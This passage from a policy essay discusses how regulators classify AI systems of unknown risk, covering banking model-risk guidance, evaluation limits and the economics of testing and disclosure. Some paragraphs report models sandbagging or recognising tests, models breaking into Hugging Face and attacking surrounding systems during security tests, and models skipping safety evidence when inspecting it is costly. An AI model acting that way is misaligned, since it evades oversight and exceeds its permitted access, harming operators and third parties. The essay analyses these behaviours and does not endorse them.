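- purpose, a judgement about what the model is for, with more weight on uses such as meeting regulatory requirements.

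Exposure and purpose together make up the model's materiality. The overall risk is the inherent risk seen in the light of that materiality.

A statistical formula can be simple but highly material, for example if it estimates defaults across $20 billion of mortgages and helps a bank meet its regulatory requirements. A neural network that predicts how many people will visit a branch on Friday is more complex but hardly matters. The bank may decide that the network is immaterial, record it, and watch for anything that would change that, such as a manager starting to use the forecasts to decide which branches to close.

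The agencies don't prescribe a formula or a set number of tiers. They expect banks that use similar models differently to rate them differently, and they warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk when people misuse it.

A bank can do much of this rating before anyone knows whether the model works. It can look up the size of the portfolio on the day it buys the model, just as bank capital rules can set a risk weight for a borrower with no credit rating. A poorly understood model therefore still gets a class, often a higher one than if the bank understood it better, because thin data and untested assumptions raise its inherent risk.

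### What the footnote leaves out

The mortgage chatbot gets no such rating, because a footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. The footnote also excludes agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) and says that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything outside the guidance. The bank remains responsible for controlling the chatbot, but the agencies have put off saying what good control would look like.

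The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning, which produces some odd boundaries. For example, it covers a conventional learned model that a bank uses to score mortgage applications. If the bank replaces that model with a generative one that reads the whole application and gives a score, the guidance no longer applies, even though the new model makes the same kind of decision and the bank probably understands it less well.

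The agencies gave novelty as their reason for the exclusion, and nowhere suggested that these systems are low-risk. The American Banker piece says most commentators took the footnote as a sign that regulators were stepping back, and disagrees with them. The commentators did have some grounds, since the OCC (2026) connected the revision with continuing efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden" when announcing it.

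### What regulators did next

The agencies had promised to issue their request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI. They had not issued it by mid-June, according to DefenseStorm (2026), a security company that writes for banks, and they do not seem to have done so by early December.

Supervisors did not wait for it. In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that supervisors had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

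On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to the systems that the April footnote had excluded. Following a presidential order, the OCC calls these systems "super intelligence", a term it uses to mean roughly what others call AI. The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank's classification may depend on what would happen if the system failed, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

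Under this approach, the bank could place the mortgage chatbot in a low tier while it only explains published loan terms and passes difficult questions to staff. If the bank later lets it change a customer's payment date, the same language model would belong in a higher tier because it could then act on the customer's account. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. Besides autonomy, the bank could consider whether a decision is reversible, how sensitive the data are and whether anyone can explain the output.

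Less than seven months after leaving these systems out for being too new, the OCC had found a basis for classifying them. The consequences of a wrong payment change much more slowly than language models, which change every few months. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that nobody can classify a novel system sensibly, because the tiers are only illustrations and the OCC expects to revise them regularly. The OCC does not expect banks to use the document to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC also issued the document without the two other agencies that had joined it in issuing the April guidance.

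### Using a model before anyone has validated it

For the models it does cover, SR 26-2 offers an alternative to deferral when risk is unknown. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that a bank may sometimes have to use the model sooner, for example to meet an urgent business need. In that case, sound practice is to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

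Suppose a sudden recession makes the bank's model for predicting loan defaults useless, and its analysts build a replacement in a week. Until the validators finish, the bank could use the replacement only for loans below $200,000, have staff review every refusal, and compare the model's predictions with missed payments each month. This is close to a provisional tier, because it has interim safeguards and everyone knows which evidence is missing. But the agencies set no deadline for the validation and no consequence if it never happens, so a bank could keep using an unvalidated model for years under controls it chose itself.

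The same document thus has a rule for unvalidated formulas but not for unvalidated chatbots. The bank is still free to apply that rule to its chatbot. It could launch the chatbot for existing customers only, keep it away from questions about individual eligibility, and have staff read a sample of its answers every day. A bank with a good risk department would probably take such steps anyway, so the agencies' omission matters more at a bank without one.

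### The same chatbot under other guidance

The agencies' 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, had no exclusion for AI. If the bank had launched its chatbot in 2024, it would first have had to decide whether the chatbot was a model. This was unclear because SR 11-7 defined a model as something that produces "quantitative estimates", and a chatbot produces sentences. A cautious bank would have treated it as a model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* lists what followed for each model: a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring.

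SR 11-7 also covered models that a bank could not validate before use because it lacked the data. The bank was expected to document the problem, tell users and senior management, and compensate for the uncertainty with other controls. Using models before validation is therefore an old practice in banking, and the 2026 guidance mainly restates the earlier approach more loosely. SR 11-7 also called for a review of every model at least once a year, while the 2026 guidance lets the timing vary with the model and its purpose.

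Canada has taken the opposite approach to the United States. Its banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published a revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. OSFI's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning, so a Canadian bank's chatbot will be covered however new it is. The bank has to give the chatbot a risk rating, based on factors such as its purpose, its complexity and its effect on customers. That rating determines how thoroughly the bank reviews the chatbot and who has to approve it, so the bank has to choose a rating before the review is complete. The first rating is therefore bound to be provisional, and the bank can revise it as it learns more.

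Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks that have permission to calculate capital using their own models. The PRA's definition of a model allows for output in words as well as numbers, which settles the question SR 11-7 left open about chatbots. A British bank would assign the chatbot to a tier based on its materiality and complexity, and for AI, complexity includes how well anyone can explain what the system does. The bank's validators should then reassess the tier independently, so that the team that wants to launch the chatbot doesn't make the final decision. To use the chatbot before validation, the bank has to follow an exceptions process that includes approval and escalation to more senior people. A small building society without permission to use its own capital models falls outside SS1/23 and could launch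 an identical chatbot without any of these steps.

Both foreign regulators classify the chatbot without claiming to know how risky it is. This is possible because the bank rates what depends on the chatbot and how hard it is to understand, and leaves validation to determine how well it works. E-23 has not taken effect, so there is no evidence from it yet on whether this approach leads to better-controlled chatbots or only to more paperwork.

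### Objections to deferral, and some replies

Deferral on grounds of novelty can leave the newest systems with the least scrutiny. A familiar statistical formula gets an independent check before first use, but the bank decides what checks to apply to a system that nobody fully understands. Agents make this worse, according to the American Banker article on unanswered questions, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input and the bank may struggle to say who is accountable for the result. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that a group of state attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

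One reply is that supervisors can examine a system that their guidance doesn't cover. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October, citing unnamed sources, that the Federal Reserve and two other top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners have tools they can use without new rules. So the chatbot may get a good deal of attention. But without a published standard, a bank has to guess what a good answer is, and two examiners may want different ones. The state and OCC documents should help with that.

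Critics also argue that deferral without an end date amounts to an exemption, and the regulators' record gives this argument some support. Federal agencies asked banks how they used and controlled AI in March 2021, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks' Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). The CFPB's *Request for information and comment on financial institutions' use of artificial intelligence* explains that this was partly to help the agencies decide whether banks needed any clarifications. Five years later, the same regulators excluded the newest AI from their guidance and promised another request for information, without giving a date.

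The OCC's framework shows that an open-ended deferral can end fairly quickly, at least in part, but this one might just as easily have lasted another five years. The agencies could have written that generative AI would come under the guidance in April 2028 unless they decided otherwise first. Legislators can move such a date, as the EU did with its high-risk duties, but they then have to explain in public why they aren't ready, which the US agencies have not had to do.

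The April guidance may not matter much, because it is not enforceable. The agencies say that failing to follow it will not bring supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) specifies that this applies to non-compliance "alone", and all three agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of law or to unsafe banking. Even if the guidance had covered the chatbot, the bank could have ignored it without penalty, so excluding the chatbot removed no requirement. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat sees a wider problem. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senator has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that these could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

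Unenforceable guidance can still have some effect. The bank's validators could have cited it when they asked for money to test the chatbot, and now they have to make the case themselves. Banks also pay attention to any indication of what examiners will ask. Morrison Foerster recommends the OCC's November framework to its readers for that reason, even though the framework creates no requirements. It is hard to say how much this affects the chatbots that customers use, and neither the agencies nor their critics offer figures.

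Deferral is tolerable in banking probably more because of supervisors than because of the guidance. Examiners visit the bank, can demand its records and can act against unsafe practices whether or not anyone has classified the chatbot. The small chemistry firm has no examiner, so if a legislator deferred classifying its model on the same grounds of novelty, the firm could sell the model for years before anyone in government asked what it could do.

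## Whether testing can settle a system's class in time

If an official asked what the small firm's chemistry model could do, somebody would have to test it. Each way of handling unknown risk depends on evidence from such tests. A provisional tier works only if the named evidence arrives, a precautionary default is fair only if a safe system can be shown to be safe, and deferral is worth its risks only if the regulator learns something by waiting.

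Tests can quickly show that a model has a dangerous ability when success is easy to check. They are much worse at showing that a model lacks one, and the most realistic tests take longer than leading developers take to release their next model.

### Why presence is easier to show than absence

If a model breaks into a well-secured test computer without help even once, it has the ability to do so. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped too early.

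Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has drawn out everything the model can do. Scores often rise significantly when researchers retest the same underlying model with better methods. For this reason, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, holds that if a claim about a model's abilities omits how the researchers prompted and equipped the model, it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

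Chance makes failures even harder to interpret. If a model attempts an attack 100 times and always fails, testers can be 95% confident only that its success rate in that set-up is below about 3%. An attacker who ran a model with a 3% success rate 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower that limit to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row, and someone might still find a set-up later that makes the model more successful.

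Tests can still rule out some risks. A model that fails undergraduate chemistry questions, even with good tools and many attempts, is very unlikely to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out of a model. The paper's greater concern is that a model acting by itself might use abilities its testers never found.

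Testers often have to use a substitute for the harm they care about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of biological weapons. Researchers can't let an amateur try to build one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. An easy substitute like this is informative mainly when the model fails, because the real task requires the same knowledge and much more. A model that passes might still be of little use in a laboratory, so Anthropic could no longer use its quick biology tests to settle whether its models were dangerous once the models passed them.

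### What it takes to rule an ability out

To convince a regulator that its model can't help an amateur make a nerve agent, the chemistry firm would have to test the model on something the amateur would need to do, such as planning a difficult but harmless synthesis. It would have to remove the model's refusals and add the tools a determined attacker would use, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, and report that set-up. Some tasks would have to be too hard for the model, because if it solved them all, the test wouldn't show the limits of its ability. The firm should also state beforehand how large an effect would matter, and include enough attempts or participants to detect it.

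Some models recognise tests or underperform on them, so a low score needs supporting evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks from the non-profit's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. An evaluator can't make the second check without the developer's cooperation.

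Even a careful test needs a margin for error. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating scores as lower limits on what a model can do. The margin has to cover techniques that people invent after the test. It should be widest for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot withdraw them when someone finds a better technique.

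### A laboratory trial with amateurs

Anthropic did not name the extensive laboratory trial that had left it uncertain about biology, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They thank four Anthropic employees, among others, for help with the study. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded.

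The trial involved 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where nobody taught them the techniques. They worked on five harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

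Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With only nine finishers, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

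Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% in the internet group. The AI group also generally got further through the steps of each task. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

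A trial large enough to detect a doubling from 6.6% would be expensive. It would need about 350 people in each group, or about 700 in all, according to the planning method that Hong and colleagues used. If they attended as often as the participants in that study, they would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory, and their pay alone would come to $2 million at $20 an hour. Even a precise result might not settle a model's tier, because Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic training, and nobody had said whether a 1.4-fold increase was significant.

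The models had also aged by the time the paper came out on 18 February 2026. Claude Opus 4 was about a month old when the trial began and nearly nine months old by then, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and participants did not get Opus 4.1 until four days before the end. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, which would involve newer models, better tools and more practised users.

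### When the tasks run out

Tests on software tasks are faster, but evaluators are running out of tasks that the best models fail. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In January, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). This narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, lowering the upper limit from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

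The improvement lasted about one model generation. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR already called the larger collection "nearly saturated". Opus 4.6, which came out that month, succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the upper limit of that estimate was 60 hours. By May, METR had added a warning to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

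When a model can do all but a few of the test tasks, analysts' small decisions have more effect on its estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, though it made little difference for most models. Errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could also have inflated the leading models' horizons. Correcting these errors might lower the horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

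In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. After adding much longer tasks, METR found that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The length of task that the best models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the new task collection are estimates, and few of its tasks test judgement.

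ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. Evaluators can therefore be fairly sure how fast models are improving without knowing whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold, which they need to know to classify it.

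Harder tasks would help for a while. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a member of METR's staff, considers 50 new tasks that would each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task to measure how long people need would take 3,200 hours and probably cost more than $1 million. Models might master the tasks before the benchmark was ready. The post predicts that if progress continues at its current rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

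When Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for automated research, the company surveyed 16 of its own researchers, who said the model could not fully replace an entry-level colleague. Such a survey is quick and cheap, but outsiders have good reason to doubt a developer's employees on this question.

Giving outsiders more access does not guarantee a clear answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't judge it themselves.

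A model that reaches the top of a test's scale is not necessarily dangerous. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check, whereas real work often depends on other people and unclear goals. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. But models reach the top of some tests because they have gained the capabilities those tests were designed to detect. The METR staff member's post argues that if AI keeps improving, even correct measurements will eventually stop being reassuring.

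### Clear answers within weeks

OpenAI could settle Astra's tier in under four weeks partly because its testers could use real targets, including a well-defended browser and operating system, without hurting anyone. In one test, the model combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. Testing on real targets avoids disputes about whether a substitute task was realistic.

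OpenAI also tested how its models behave after some of its other models broke into Hugging Face in July. It gave the models extremely difficult security tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is firm evidence of a problem. Astra's is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of situations OpenAI thought to test.

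Testing can quickly clear a model that is far below the threshold. In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, when its task collection still contained many longer tasks that no model could do. Such a measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but equipment breaks, and people have to check whether the model cheated. Most commercial AI systems are far less capable than frontier models, so a few weeks of testing might rule out the worst dangers for a large share of them.

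### Which evidence suits which kind of unknown

The time available for a test depends on how soon a newer model replaces the one being tested. METR's results page lists five successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and April 2026, or about one every two months. Developers can lengthen that interval, as Anthropic did when it paused general releases in November. A small firm may sell the same model for years, so even a slow test can finish in time to be useful.

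| Why the risk is unknown | What would help most | Rough time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the system | Testing | One to a few weeks if a suitable test exists |
| Test results are inconclusive | More testing, if testers can observe the harmful ability directly or in a close substitute | Four weeks for Astra; eight months from first session to paper for the laboratory trial |
| No valid test exists | A harder test where the old one is saturated; a political judgement where nobody agrees how to score the harm | Months, and possibly over $1 million, for a harder test |
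| Nobody knows how customers will use the system | Field monitoring, or binding limits on use | Weeks to months for common uses; cheap if the provider already keeps logs |
| The scheme does not list the harm | Usually neither, until somebody notices the harm | Often years, including the time to change the rules |

It makes sense to start with cheap tests when nobody has tested a system. If the chemistry firm's model can't answer basic questions about dangerous synthesis under strong elicitation, the regulator can rule out that danger within weeks. If the model answers them correctly, its risk is still unknown, and the firm may need a trial with human participants. The firm probably couldn't afford a trial on the scale of the one in 2025, let alone one with 700 people.

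Inconclusive results in biology are the hardest case for leading developers, who will probably replace a model before anyone finishes a laboratory trial of it. Under a precautionary default, a safe model would therefore spend most of its commercial life in the high tier. A trial could still be useful if regulators applied its result to a whole line of models. If the trial showed that one model gave amateurs substantial help, regulators could reasonably assume the same of its successors, but a finding of no help would become outdated much sooner because the next model might help them.

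Even where there is no valid test, part of the harm may be measurable. If a hiring tool selects 10% of men and 8% of women, detecting the gap reliably takes about 3,200 applicants of each sex. A large employer may get that many within months, but a small one may never. Legislators or courts have to decide how to weigh a two-point gap against faster hiring, and how to score an insult to someone's dignity. They can do this before the data arrive, because no number of applicants would settle either question.

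Field monitoring is most useful when the uncertainty is about how customers use a system. A provider that samples its office chatbot's logs, as far as privacy law allows, could learn within weeks whether employers are using it to screen applicants. Deferring classification looks best in such cases, provided someone keeps and reads the logs.

Monitoring is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. With the chemistry firm's model, the first incident to reveal the risk might be a nerve agent attack. Even if 10,000 uses pass without an incident, the true rate could be as high as three in 10,000, which would be intolerable for an event that kills thousands of people.

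Harms that a scheme doesn't list can go unaddressed even when there is plenty of evidence of them. The EU, for example, was late to ban nudification apps. More testing would have done little to speed up the ban, because the EU lacked a rule that covered the apps.

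## When it pays a developer to measure risk

Even when a quick and accurate test exists, the developer usually decides whether to run it. That decision depends heavily on how a scheme treats untested systems, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a developer has built an AI system with a 30% chance of being dangerous enough for the high tier. The high tier's duties would cost the developer $10 million over the system's commercial life, and the low tier has no duties. If the system is safe, putting it in the high tier wastes that $10 million. If it is dangerous and goes into the low tier, it does $200 million of harm. A test costs $1 million, and we assume for now that it is always accurate.

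### The regulator's choice

If the system isn't tested, the regulator has to choose a tier without knowing whether it is dangerous. Let p be the chance that it is. If over-classification costs $10 million and under-classification costs $200 million, the expected cost of mistakes, in millions of dollars, is 200p in the low tier and 10(1 − p) in the high tier. The high tier has the lower expected cost when p is above 1/21, or about 5%. At 30%, the expected cost is $60 million in the low tier and $7 million in the high tier.

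In general, the threshold is the loss from over-classification divided by the sum of the losses from over-classification and under-classification. If under-classification were only three times as bad as over-classification, the threshold would be 25%. If it were a thousand times as bad, as it might be for a system that could help someone make a nerve agent, the threshold would be about 0.1%.

A test is worth buying if the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the test does. For the system in the example, a $1 million test would save an expected $7 million of wasted duties. The same test would be worth buying for any system with a chance of danger between 0.5% and 90%. Outside that range, the regulator is already so likely to be right that the test would save less than it costs.

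A test that makes mistakes is worth less than a perfect one, and may be worth nothing. If a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a test catches only two dangerous systems out of ten, a clean result leaves the chance at about 8%, still above the 5% threshold. The regulator should therefore keep the system in the high tier whatever the result, so the test isn't worth running even if it's free.

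### The developer's choice

The developer faces different costs. Let q be the chance that the test shows high risk, B the burden of the high tier, t the cost of the test and u the burden that the scheme puts on an untested system. A developer that tests pays t, and has a chance q of also having to pay B. A developer that doesn't test pays u. Testing therefore pays only if

u > qB + t.

If q = 0.3, B = $10 million and t = $1 million, measuring risk pays the developer only if the untested burden exceeds $4 million. This condition leaves out the $200 million of harm because people other than the developer suffer it.

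A precautionary default sets u at 10, so testing saves the developer an expected $6 million. Deferral sets u at zero, so testing costs the developer an expected $4 million. Under deferral, even a free test would leave the developer worse off on average, since it has a 30% chance of triggering $10 million of duties and no chance of saving money.

With a provisional tier, whether testing pays depends on whether the tier expires and what replaces it, even if the interim safeguards are equally strict. Suppose the system will be on sale for four years, the high tier costs $2.5 million a year and the interim safeguards cost $0.5 million a year. If the provisional tier never expires, not testing costs the developer $2 million in total, and testing doesn't pay. If the tier expires into the high tier after one year, not testing costs $8 million, and the developer will test. If it expires into the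 low tier after one year, not testing costs only $0.5 million. But a one-year deadline has no effect on a developer that replaces its system after six months, unless the successor inherits the deadline.

Slow tests also weaken the incentive to test under a precautionary default, because the developer must meet the high tier's duties while it waits for the result. If the result comes halfway through the system's commercial life, the expected saving falls from $7 million to $3.5 million. Once six sevenths of that life have passed, a $1 million test no longer pays for itself. A leading developer that releases a new model every two months would therefore get no classification benefit from an eight-month laboratory trial of the old one.

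Duties in the low tier also make testing less attractive, because a developer saves less when a test places its system there. If the low tier cost $2 million, the burden on an untested system would have to exceed $5.4 million for testing to pay.

The condition leaves out some of the reasons developers have to test. They may want to avoid hurting people, and a test can help them improve the product or win over a cautious customer. If such benefits were worth more than $4 million to the developer in the example, it would test even under deferral.

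*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) offers some experimental evidence, though the decision-makers were AI models. Four models could inspect safety evidence before acting. When inspection was free and created no obligations, all four inspected every time. A charge of 60 points cut the rate to between 18% and 72%. When inspection was free but a bad finding could delay or cancel the deployment, two models still always inspected, while OpenAI's o3 did so 40% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Without the threat of cancellation, those two rates rose to 86% and 96%, even though the models still had a duty to fix any problem. In the terms of the example, t discouraged all four models, while B discouraged only two. Companies may well not respond in the same proportions.

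### Developers who expect bad news

We have assumed so far that the developer knows no more than the regulator. In practice, the developer has probably watched its system for months and can guess what a test would find.

Suppose 100 developers each have a system. Half of them expect a 10% chance of a bad test result and half expect a 50% chance, so the average is still 30%. The regulator can't tell the two groups apart, so it puts every system in a provisional tier that costs the developer $5 million. Developers in the first group expect to pay $2 million if they test, so they test, while those in the second expect to pay $6 million, so they don't. The systems left untested have a 50% chance of being dangerous, compared with 30% for the whole group.

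*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) notes the same effect among firms that sell to consumers. If firms have different beliefs about their own products, consumers will take a firm's decision not to test as a sign that its product is more harmful than average.

A missing test is evidence of danger only under some rules. Under deferral, no developer in the example has a reason to test, so the untested systems are as dangerous as the average. Under a precautionary default, they all test. Unlike a species that biologists haven't studied, a developer can choose whether to test, and the scheme influences that choice. A regulator can learn a good deal from a missing test if the developer could have used one to escape an expensive tier, but very little if the developer had nothing to gain. The regulator should also check whether the developer could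 afford the test, because a missing test doesn't show whether a small company feared the result or couldn't raise $1 million.

### Hiding a bad result

A developer that tests may also be able to keep the result to itself. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why withholding it might not help. Suppose tests put the risk of four developers' systems at 5%, 20%, 35% and 60%. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 30%. The developers at 5% and 20% then gain by publishing. Buyers now assume 47.5% for the two that remain silent, so the developer at 35% publishes as well. Buyers can then infer that the last silent developer has the riskiest system. Economists call this unravelling.

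Unravelling requires that buyers know the developer has a result, that they can trust what it publishes, and that publishing costs little. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that when a seller's disclosure cost varies, full disclosure can be an equilibrium only if that cost never exceeds the value of what is being sold. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) questions whether these conditions hold in AI markets, where suppliers can publish flattering benchmark scores and say little about limitations or safety risks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored 32% for disclosing their models' risks, lower than their score for disclosing capabilities.

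In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye pointed out another obstacle: a silent seller may have nothing to disclose. Suppose 100 developers each have a system with a 30% chance of being dangerous, and only 60 of them have been able to test. Of those, 42 get a clean result and publish it, while 18 get a bad one and keep quiet. The 40 untested developers are silent too, and about 12 of their systems are dangerous. About 30 of the 58 silent developers therefore have dangerous systems, so outsiders put the chance of danger for each at 52%. A developer that knows its system is dangerous benefits from staying silent, because outsiders can't distinguish it from the developers that haven't tested.

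How much a developer gains from hiding a bad result also depends on the rule. A buyer might pay more for a system with a 52% chance of being dangerous than for one that is certainly dangerous, but a regulator with a 5% threshold will put both in the high tier. Under a precautionary default, then, hiding the result doesn't get the developer a lower tier. The developer gains most under deferral, because its system stays free of special duties as long as it doesn't disclose the result.

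### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring developers to disclose what they find is a remedy for hidden results, but it can also reduce how much they find out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that the value of developers' transparency is limited by the information they have.

If the developer in the example may hide a bad result, that result costs it the untested burden u instead of B. Testing then pays if u > t + qu, which simplifies to u > t/(1 − q), or about $1.4 million. If the developer must disclose the result, testing still pays only if u exceeds $4 million. A provisional tier that costs a developer between $1.4 million and $4 million will therefore induce testing only if developers may hide bad results.

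Suppose the provisional tier costs developers $2 million and covers 100 systems. Without a duty to disclose test results, every developer tests, about 70 publish clean results and move to the low tier, and the 30 dangerous systems stay in the provisional tier. With the duty, nobody tests and all 100 stay there, so the regulator learns less. If the tier costs $5 million, developers test with or without the duty, and the duty moves the 30 dangerous systems to the high tier.

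Polinsky and Shavell analysed a more general form of this trade-off. In their model, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product does, at a price that differs from firm to firm. Consumers don't know whether a silent firm has tested. If the law forces firms to disclose, consumers learn everything the firms know, but fewer firms test. If firms may stay silent, more of them test, and consumers hear about a larger number of safe products but not about the dangerous ones. They conclude that either rule can be better for society.

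Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied free tests. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers don't believe a seller who claims not to have run a free test. They take silence as a sign of bad results, so the seller may as well test and publish. When disclosure is compulsory, buyers infer that a silent seller hasn't tested, and they assume the product is of average quality. Compulsory disclosure therefore makes it safer not to test. In the example, a developer with a duty to disclose would refuse even a free test if the untested burden were below $3 million.

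*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) considers a firm that risks a fine if it withholds what it finds. Tougher monitoring reduces selective reporting but also discourages the firm from looking for information, so the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting.

Discouraging tests isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and favours compulsory disclosure for sellers. Some information helps a seller get a better price without making anything more valuable. A precautionary default can cause similar waste. If a system has only a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a test that costs $1 million prevents an expected $0.2 million of harm, but the system's developer will still run it to escape $10 million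 of duties.

A regulator could avoid the trade-off by requiring developers both to test and to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would be best if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do it. They mention US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and that don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. A list of compulsory tests for AI would probably have similar gaps, and the regulator would have to revise it much more often.

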